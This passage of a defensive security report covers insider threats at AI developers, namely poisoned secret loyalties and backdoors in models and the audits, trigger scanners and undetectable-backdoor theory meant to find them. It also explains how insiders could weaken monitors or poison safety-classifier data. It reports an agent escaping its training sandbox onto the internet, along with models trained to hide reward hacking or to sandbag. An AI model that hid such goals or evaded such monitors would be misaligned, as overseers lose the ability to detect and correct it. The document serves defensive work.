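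Installing a loyalty may take much more poisoned data than installing a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to praise the politician whenever it saw a fixed phrase, and after 896 training samples it did so every time. The loyalty took the whole set of about 60,000. In a dataset of a million examples, that would be 6 per cent, close to the middle row of the table. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that filtering is therefore more promising against loyalties than against backdoors. A more capable model might need fewer examples, though.

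### What access to the weights adds

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game to test whether auditors could uncover a hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three could examine the weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

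According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could reveal it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as government regulation. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the game how much each contributed.

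*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game in which auditors tried to identify models that deliberately do badly on tests. To win outright, they had to assign at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging to every such model and no more than 50 per cent to any honest one. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

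With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent without access to the weights. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

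Often the investigator had the evidence but did not use it. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator would probably make better use of such clues. This one also had no tool for searching the training data, which Marks's successful teams could do. But it knew that every target had a planted behaviour, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

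### Scanners for triggers

Other white-box tools look specifically for a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that uses the fact that models tend to memorise their training data. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of poisoned examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by how they affect the model's attention and output. It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though that sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 per cent. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner mainly finds fixed triggers.

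Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base give very similar rankings. Khilar therefore compares each token's score *s* with its scores in a few clean models:

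*z* = (*s* − average clean score) / (standard deviation of clean scores).

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest *z* was part of the trigger. These backdoors were in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters each.

Khilar then played the attacker and trained models to keep this score low. The method no longer found the trigger, and the backdoor worked as well as before. An outside attacker might not know which test a developer uses, but an insider may be able to read the audit code. The method also depends on a base model that has not been tampered with, so the developer needs a signed checkpoint from before the suspect training began.

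Some tools give an auditor a clue to the trigger rather than the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose backdoor responded to a special deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, though none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor could use such phrases to search the training data.

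Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, can detect prompts that set off a backdoor. On models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, probes scored a triggering prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. They are most useful for monitoring a model in use, rather than for searching it beforehand, because a probe can't react until somebody supplies the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but found that the features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching those features off might therefore leave the backdoor working.

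### What TrojAI found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors in finished models was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

The programme's teams used two main methods. In weight analysis, they looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. This is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has similar models to compare, but it is much less effective on large ones. In a study Khilar cites, a detector separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In trigger inversion, the teams worked backwards from suspicious behaviour to an input that causes it. This was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions,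 but it needs far more computation.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Newer scanners have been better than this suggests at detecting fixed trigger phrases in medium-sized models, but they haven't solved the problem of abstract triggers.

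TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut from data that nobody had tampered with. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this without having planted anything. A developer that finds a strange trigger therefore can't assume that a colleague put it there. Removal was also unsolved, because the teams could weaken a backdoor but couldn't be sure that they had removed all of it.

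IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organisations download or buy models and can't see how they were trained. An AI developer that has kept good training records has more evidence to examine. Reese and colleagues recommend combining model tests with careful data sourcing, provenance checks and monitoring.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might eventually detect most of the backdoors in these experiments, but detection has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that there are backdoors no efficient test can detect, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

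Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h*′ a backdoored one. A test *D* examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a practical amount of time (polynomial in the size of the model), the difference

|Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. A test then flags backdoored models no more often than honest ones.

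The paper describes two kinds of backdoor. The first uses digital signatures and can be added to any classifier. Someone with the secret key can slightly change an input to get whatever answer they want from the classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. This guarantee covers only black-box tests, and someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

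The other kind of backdoor resists white-box tests, even by someone who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for networks with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the genuine data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, such as continuous learning with errors.

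*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to some deep networks. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers to *m*, any test's advantage over guessing whether a network has the backdoor is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), however much computing power the tester has. The result requires a first layer that is a fixed random matrix, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range.

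Ordinary language models aren't built this way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier extension to some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use and requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. The theory therefore shows that no test can work for every model, but it doesn't show whether anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a frontier model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that an attacker who can only poison data cannot get this kind of protection. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if an input *x* is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker trains the model on a sample *S* of inputs labelled according to *V*. Suppose the resulting backdoor fails to respond to a fraction *ε*₁ of triggers and responds by mistake to a fraction *ε*₀ of other inputs. Now let *g*(*x*) be 1 whenever the backdoor responds to *x*. Then

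Pr[*g*(*x*) ≠ *V*(*x*)] ≤ max(*ε*₀, *ε*₁).

The attacker's model has therefore learned the secret rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the procedure and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot train a model to follow a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on one number in a list of 16, the attacker and the defender both reached roughly 85 to 94 per cent accuracy. When it depended on all 16 numbers in a way designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance.

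The defender needs the weights and representative examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Getting those examples may be the hardest part. The proof also assumes that the secret reaches the model only through the labels, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes the weights, tampers with the random numbers or optimises the training inputs.

The insider's access therefore affects what a later search can find. Controls on checkpoints and random numbers would force an attacker to use poisoned data, which cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Choi's rule, under which a hash of the training data determines the starting weights, should have a similar effect, because the attacker could no longer choose those weights.

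### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds whole numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two answers. The *u*s cancel, and the user never gives the program the original question. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls to about 1 per cent.

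To apply this to a model, the defender replaces the input an attacker chose with random inputs, on which the model is probably correct, and works out the answer to the original input from the model's outputs. This works even against undetectable backdoors and doesn't require the model's weights. But the correct answers to different inputs must be mathematically related. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for correct answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for good legal advice. The method also requires the model to be right on most inputs, so it would not help against a loyalty that slants a large share of its answers.

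Further training is easier to apply to a language model, but its results are less certain. The signature-based backdoors of 2022 can survive it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training. In its developers' tests, this method made backdoor removal more effective, even though they did not know the trigger.

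A developer with good records can avoid the problem by returning to a signed checkpoint from before the suspect data entered the run and retraining without that data. Retraining is affordable if the data entered during fine-tuning but very expensive if it entered early in pre-training.

### Which searches are feasible

Under Davidson's Plan B, auditors have only the model. Most successful searches have needed more than that, and the developer can supply the rest only if it kept the right records.

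| Search | What it can find today | What it needs from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | Behaviour that appears in ordinary use, or a loyalty the auditor already suspects | A likely beneficiary, and a clean model for comparison |
| Scanning for memorised triggers | Fixed phrases in small and medium-sized models | Nothing to run the scan, but the full dataset to trace the phrase to its author |
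| Comparing weights | Fixed triggers in very small models, if the attacker did not prepare for the test | A signed base checkpoint and a few clean models trained from it |
| Reading the training data | Conspicuous poison | Everything used in training |

A clue from the records can narrow the search enough to make it practical. If one contributor's data mentioned five politicians unusually often, testing only those five instead of 100 possible beneficiaries would cut the number of audits from 100,000 to 5,000.

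Searching the model can also show that the record of its training data is false. Suppose a scanner gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage that appears nowhere in the signed dataset. A short phrase would prove little, because models invent text. But several hundred words that match a document found elsewhere would be strong evidence that somebody trained the model on data the record leaves out.

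## Protecting monitoring systems from staff and AI agents

Hidden behaviour that every search misses may still appear when a model is in use, so developers also monitor their models as they run. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that scores how suspicious a model's behaviour looks. A safety classifier is a monitor trained to label text as harmful or harmless. When a score passes a threshold, the monitor sends an alert, and a halt system can stop the job. Insiders build and maintain these systems, so a hostile one could weaken a model's monitor without tampering with the model itself.

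People may not notice a weakened monitor, because it sends fewer alerts, and that is also what happens when nothing is wrong.

### From a suspicious action to a stopped job

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's monitoring works. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators read the model's actions and any available reasoning, looking for signs such as unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

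In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its training sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and onto the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first reached an outside chatbot, and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

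Nothing suggests that an insider interfered, but one who wanted that agent to keep running would not have needed to tamper with the monitor, which worked. A developer should therefore test the whole process, from the first suspicious action to the stopped job. It could stage a harmless imitation of forbidden behaviour every week and time how long the job takes to stop. The people who operate the monitor shouldn't know when these drills will happen.

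### Who may change a monitor

People and agents should not be able to change the monitors that watch them. Researchers have innocent reasons to want less monitoring. False alarms interrupt their work, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the model work it covers. A hostile researcher could give the same reasons, so a separate team should own the monitor's code, training data and thresholds. That team should also be monitored, preferably with a monitor that somebody else built.

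The same rule should stop an AI coding agent from editing its own monitor. The rule will become harder to follow if models soon do most security work, including defending against other models, as OpenAI expects.

Alert thresholds need particular care because a small edit can have a large effect. Suppose a monitor scores each action from 0 to 100 and sends an alert for scores of 90 or above. It produces 200 alerts a day, nearly all false. Either a tired, honest engineer or a hostile one might well propose raising the threshold to 97, which would cut the alerts to 60 a day.

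A reviewer asked to approve a new alert threshold sees only one number replacing another. To show the effect of the change, the system should run the past month's actions, along with some planted bad ones, through the monitor at both thresholds. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted actions at the old threshold and 70 at the new one, the reviewer can decide whether fewer alarms justify missing 25 more. Two people should approve the change, at least one from outside the monitored team.

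Large changes to an alert threshold, in either direction, should need two approvals. A hostile insider could lower the threshold until it produced so many alerts that staff stopped reading them, much as the guards at Y-12 got used to false alarms. Exemptions for particular jobs should expire automatically.

The monitor's log should record the threshold in force, a hash of the monitor, every score, and the name of anyone who dismissed an alert. The monitored team shouldn't control this log, and neither should the team that runs the monitor, which could otherwise hide its own tampering. If the log also keeps the original actions, a third team can later run a different monitor over them and look for anything the first one missed.

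### The data that trains a safety classifier

An insider could also weaken a classifier through its training data. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a few dozen poisoned examples can compromise a safety classifier, and that testers trying to break it would probably not notice. The second finding is less certain because the study used fixed sets of test prompts, and human testers who adapted their attacks might have noticed more.

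They recommend restricting access to the classifier's training data. They did not test whether reading all of the data would help, but doing so is more practical for a classifier than for a language model. Suppose 30 examples out of 30,000 are bad. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of them only 26 per cent of the time, and a reviewer would need to read about 2,850 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Reading all 30,000 at a minute each would take 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person. A large AI company can afford that, and afterwards reviewers only have to read what changes. Their job is also easier than reviewing a language model's training data, because each example is a text with a label, and a second reader can usually judge whether the label is right.

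A developer should treat this data like reward code, require two people to approve each change, and worry more about who can edit it than who can read it.

### Who can dismiss an alert

If at most *k* insiders are compromised, sending each alert to *k* + 1 people guarantees that at least one honest person receives it. That person may still do nothing because they assume somebody else is dealing with it. One named person should be responsible for each alert, and the job should pause automatically if nobody clears the alert in time.

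The number of people who must agree to dismiss an alert also matters. Suppose each of the three teams that OpenAI pages has one person on duty, and each person has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If any one of them can dismiss an alert, there is about a 3 per cent chance that compromised staff could dismiss it. If two of the three must agree, the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent.

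Pausing a job should require only one person. A hostile employee could misuse this to delay work, but they would have to do it openly and under their own name, and the developer could restart the job after a check.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central halt system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that a monitor sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop. The next time that job requests model output, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that briefly stores recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

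By November 2026 the system covered all of OpenAI's research on frontier models. Services for customers run on a separate setup with its own shutdown procedures.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it is working again. An insider who switched it off to protect a misbehaving agent would therefore stop the agent. If jobs carried on while the halt system was down, switching it off would be an obvious attack.

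The harder case is an insider who leaves Control Room running but makes it ineffective. The people who could do this probably include anyone who can restore a stopped job's permission, maintains the code that checks permissions on the servers, decides which jobs the system covers, or runs the monitors that flag jobs for it to stop. All of them belong to the trusted base for the claim that OpenAI can stop a job within 35 seconds. Using any of these powers, including restarting a job, should require a second person's approval. The 35 seconds also start only after a decision by a person or monitor to stop the job, so an insider who could delay that decision by an hour would do more damage than one who slowed the system itself.

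If Control Room fails closed, one fault in it can stop all frontier research at the company, and a disgruntled insider might want to cause one. Honest engineers will also want a bypass that keeps jobs running during an outage, but anyone who can use it can in effect disable the system. The safest bypass would cover only a short list of low-risk jobs that two people had approved in advance.

American lawmakers disagree about who should control a shutdown switch. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies. An outside order would help if a company's managers refused to act. But staff would have to carry it out using the company's own halt system, so the order would give little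 protection if an insider had already weakened that system. The company also may not control every data centre where its model runs.

### Which staff security measures work on AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work that is monitored, and some of the monitoring. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) examines how much of the experience of managing human insiders applies to them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research, points out that most American rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or to "personnel". A government contractor could therefore follow those rules without ever checking on its AI agents.

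The following table combines the two works' proposals.

| Measure used for staff | Whether it carries over to an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Vetting before hiring | Loosely. Test results and a model's published documentation replace references and a CV, but there is no equivalent of a criminal record |
| Monitoring at work | Yes |
| Confidential reporting | Yes. Staff can report an agent that behaves oddly |
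| Removing unneeded access | Yes, though an agent might persuade a manager that it needs more |
| Suspension and dismissal | Yes, if the organisation decides beforehand what behaviour disqualifies an agent |
| Deterrence | Only against people who might tamper with the agent |
| Legal accountability | Unclear, for the agent and for whoever should answer for it |

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is a fair description of what a compromised account can do, but the remedies differ, as the table shows. Pistillo and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a test designed to provoke it won't necessarily do so in real use. Apollo Research does testing, so it has some interest in recommending more of it, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the rules.

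Vetting an agent is harder than vetting a person partly because an update can replace the agent's weights while its account stays the same. Martin and Mercer warn that upgrades may get less scrutiny than the original system did. A developer could tie an agent's permissions to a hash of its weights and standing instructions. The permissions would then lapse whenever either changed, and the new version would have to pass the tests again.

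Some safeguards rely on people's fear of getting caught. Randomly checking 5 per cent of an engineer's work may prevent more than 5 per cent of the harm, because the engineer could lose their career or go to prison. The developer cannot assume that a model will be deterred in the same way, so it should count only the misconduct that its checks would catch or block. This is a reason to require approval before a model takes a dangerous action.

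A developer can test an agent much more thoroughly than an employee. It can give the same agent thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave, reset it after each one, and examine its activations throughout. The results are less reassuring if the agent can tell it is being tested.

### Ten approvals from one model

A company that runs thousands of copies of a model could easily ask ten of them to review each change. If the copies share a flaw, their ten approvals may provide little more assurance than one.

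Suppose a single copy has a 20 per cent chance of missing a bad change by ordinary mistake. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a flaw, planted or accidental, that makes every copy approve this change. With *n* copies, the chance that all of them approve is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ.

The second term shrinks quickly as the company adds copies, but the first stays at 1 per cent. The table compares this with fully independent reviewers and approvals split equally between two models whose flaws are unrelated.

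| Approvals required | Independent reviewers all miss it | Copies of one model all miss it | Copies of two models all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

Ten copies of one model are about 100,000 times as likely to let the change through as ten independent reviewers. Even the figures for copies are too optimistic, because the formula treats the copies' ordinary mistakes as independent, but in practice they tend to make the same ones.

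Compromising one model adds every copy of it to *k*, the number of compromised insiders, whereas recruiting one engineer adds only one. A rule requiring approval from two insiders should therefore require two different models, or a model and a person. Models fine-tuned from the same base model should count as one, since a poisoned base model may have affected them all.

An attacker who can change the training pipeline might compromise the monitor as well as the model, so Forethought suggests that defenders may need monitors from an independent source. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another's output, which might reveal when one starts behaving strangely. This should help, but the models may be less independent than they seem because vendors train on much of the same web text.

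Using another company's model as a monitor could also expose unreleased research to a competitor. A developer can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, if it can find one capable enough. If a second monitor cost as much as OpenAI's first, running it on everything would raise the overhead from about 20 per cent to 40. Running it on a random tenth of the work would raise the overhead to 22 per cent, but it would miss a single bad action at least nine times in ten. The developer would do better to run the second monitor on all of the most sensitive work, such as changes to the first monitor, and on a sample of the rest.

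### Models that train their successors

Forethought points out that models increasingly build their successors. A compromised model might write training examples for its successor, grade the successor's answers or edit the training code. Hidden traits can pass through training data even after filtering, so the successor could acquire the same hostile goal without any person intending it.

A hostile engineer's changes can outlast their job, but the engineer needs continued access to make new ones. A model that passes its goals on to its successor creates another insider, probably with more responsibility. Testing each generation gives the developer several chances to notice. If each audit had an even chance of finding the goals and the audits failed independently, three generations would all escape detection one time in eight. The actual risk is higher if the audits tend to fail together,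 which is likely because goals that one audit misses will probably escape the same audit next time, particularly if the compromised model helps to run it.

Separation of duties should therefore apply to models too. A model that writes training data for its successor should not also grade, audit or monitor that successor. Companies will find this inconvenient because they will want to use their best model for all four jobs.

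It could help to use an older monitor that the developer trained, signed and stored before the suspect model existed, because the suspect model can't have influenced its training. However, this monitor will be less capable than newer ones and may struggle to interpret the activity it monitors. It also offers little protection if an earlier compromised model helped train both the monitor and the suspect model.

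A developer that discovers a compromised model should withdraw it and also use training-data records to find its successors, then take those off reviewing and monitoring work until people or unrelated models have tested them. This could be very disruptive if most of the developer's agents descend from the same model, so the developer needs to keep some alternatives running before it has any reason to suspect one.

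## Executives, whistleblowers and the cost of suspicion

In most companies, the people who run these safeguards answer, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive. A chief executive can dismiss the head of security, replace the engineers who review reward code, or declare an emergency that suspends the usual approvals. If one executive appoints all five members of a review panel and can remove anyone who refuses, requiring three approvals from the panel adds a delay but no independent check on that executive.

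Executives also make it harder to say what counts as tampering. An engineer who secretly rewards a model for praising one company has made an unauthorised change. If the chief executive ordered it, the company's rules may treat it as authorised, even though customers don't know about it. A ban on unauthorised changes therefore restrains executives only if someone they can't replace must also approve the change.

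### The case for worrying about executives most

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) adds an argument about manpower to Banerjee and Aarne's point about executives overriding controls. People who seized power illegally have always needed soldiers, officials and staff, any of whom could refuse to help. AI systems doing that work would not refuse if somebody had built them to obey one leader. The leader could build that loyalty openly, install it secretly, or keep the most capable systems for a small group. Executives at an AI company are well placed to do all three, because they decide what the company trains and who uses it first.

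An executive stands to gain more from a model's secret loyalty as governments adopt AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The loyalty could also outlast the executive's job, because a model trained to favour a chief executive would keep doing so after the board dismissed that person, until somebody found out.

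### How many people would have to keep quiet

Sceptics can reply that such a plot would need too many accomplices, each of whom could go to the police or the press. The table gives the chance that nobody reports the plot if each person who knows about it independently has a fixed chance of doing so.

| People who know | Each has a 3% chance of reporting | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 81% | 49% |
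| 5 | 86% | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% | 3% |
| 30 | 40% | 4% | less than 0.01% |

A plot that needs 30 people is very risky for its leader unless those people are unusually loyal or frightened. AI agents that write the data and run the training could reduce the number needed towards two, and a plot between two people will probably stay secret.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX shows that a chief executive can secretly change software to favour his own firm with very few accomplices. In 2019 FTX's engineers added a setting that let Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, run up debts that other customers could not. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX, testified that Bankman-Fried had ordered it. Only a few people understood what the setting allowed, and the public learned of it after FTX failed in 2022.

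Sceptics also argue that the risk of prosecution deters executives, and the argument has some merit. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years, and most executives have a great deal to lose. But prosecutors in his case could show that money was missing. No American law specifically prohibits giving an AI model a secret loyalty, so prosecutors would probably have to show that the company defrauded its customers or investors. Computer-crime laws mostly punish access without permission, and executives usually have permission.

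The sceptics are probably right that most executives would never try this. A developer still has reason to prepare for one who would, particularly since the same measures protect against a state that blackmails an executive or steals their credentials.

### Checks that executives can't remove

**Board approval** is an obvious remedy because a board can dismiss the chief executive, but that power can be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Lawfare points out that the safety-focused directors lost their positions. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. On either account, the board had the legal power to remove Altman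 but not enough support to keep him out. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who opposed him could lose their seat.

Boards also depend on management for information. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter with questions about its Safety and Security Committee, whose directors can delay a release. Such a committee would be a much stronger check with its own technical staff, who could read the logs without asking the people they were checking.

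**Outside key holders** could make some releases impossible without an outsider's consent. For example, the servers might load a model only if it is signed with two of three keys, held separately by the company's management, its board and an outside firm. Management would then need a signature from the board or the outside firm, and the outside firm couldn't release anything alone. But management could order the engineers it employs to maintain the servers to remove the check. If the servers used attested hardware, customers could notice the removal.

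Outside firms that hold copies of the logs can't stop a bad change, but they are cheaper and don't delay work. An executive who dismissed such a firm would not erase the copies it already had. The contract should require the firm to keep those copies for several years and to tell the board if the company ends the arrangement.

Published principles help employees as well as outsiders. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. An engineer told to train the model to favor the chief executive could see at once that the order contradicted the published text, and the executive would find it harder to present the order as ordinary policy. But publishing principles doesn't show that the company trained the model on them.

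Auditors are less independent if the executives they audit can dismiss them. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's financial auditor. AI companies could copy this arrangement without waiting for a law.

Even good auditors miss a lot. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the stock market regulator 7 per cent. Of the employees whose names were public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result. Staff may therefore be the best check on an executive, but only if they dare to report what they see. In the table above, a plot known to ten people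 stays secret 35 per cent of the time if each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, and 74 per cent of the time if fear of dismissal lowers that chance to 3 per cent.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, and accounts differ on whether they mishandled secrets or spoke up for safety. The dispute reportedly began with a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the security team called Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

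According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, the day after its search team found the recorder in the conference room. The recorder probably didn't prompt the inquiry, which was already under way.

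OpenAI said of the AI safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust, said its work required a high degree of trust, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

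The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They told NPR that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted by ABC News, he said that talking to METR was his job (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI responded with a public statement and an internal memo, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'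 firing of safety team members* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives were still asking OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Both accounts may be partly true, since an outspoken employee can break a confidentiality rule and a company can enforce that rule more eagerly against a critic.

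An earlier dispute of this kind began in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that the company cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is right, his warning about hostile insiders was part of the reason OpenAI treated him as a threat.

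### Telling a leak from a warning

An insider-risk team looks for people who take sensitive information outside approved channels, and a whistleblower may do just that. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal asked how two features of Astra's design would affect oversight of the model. A competitor might want details of those features to copy them, while a senator might need the same details because the features make the model harder to monitor.

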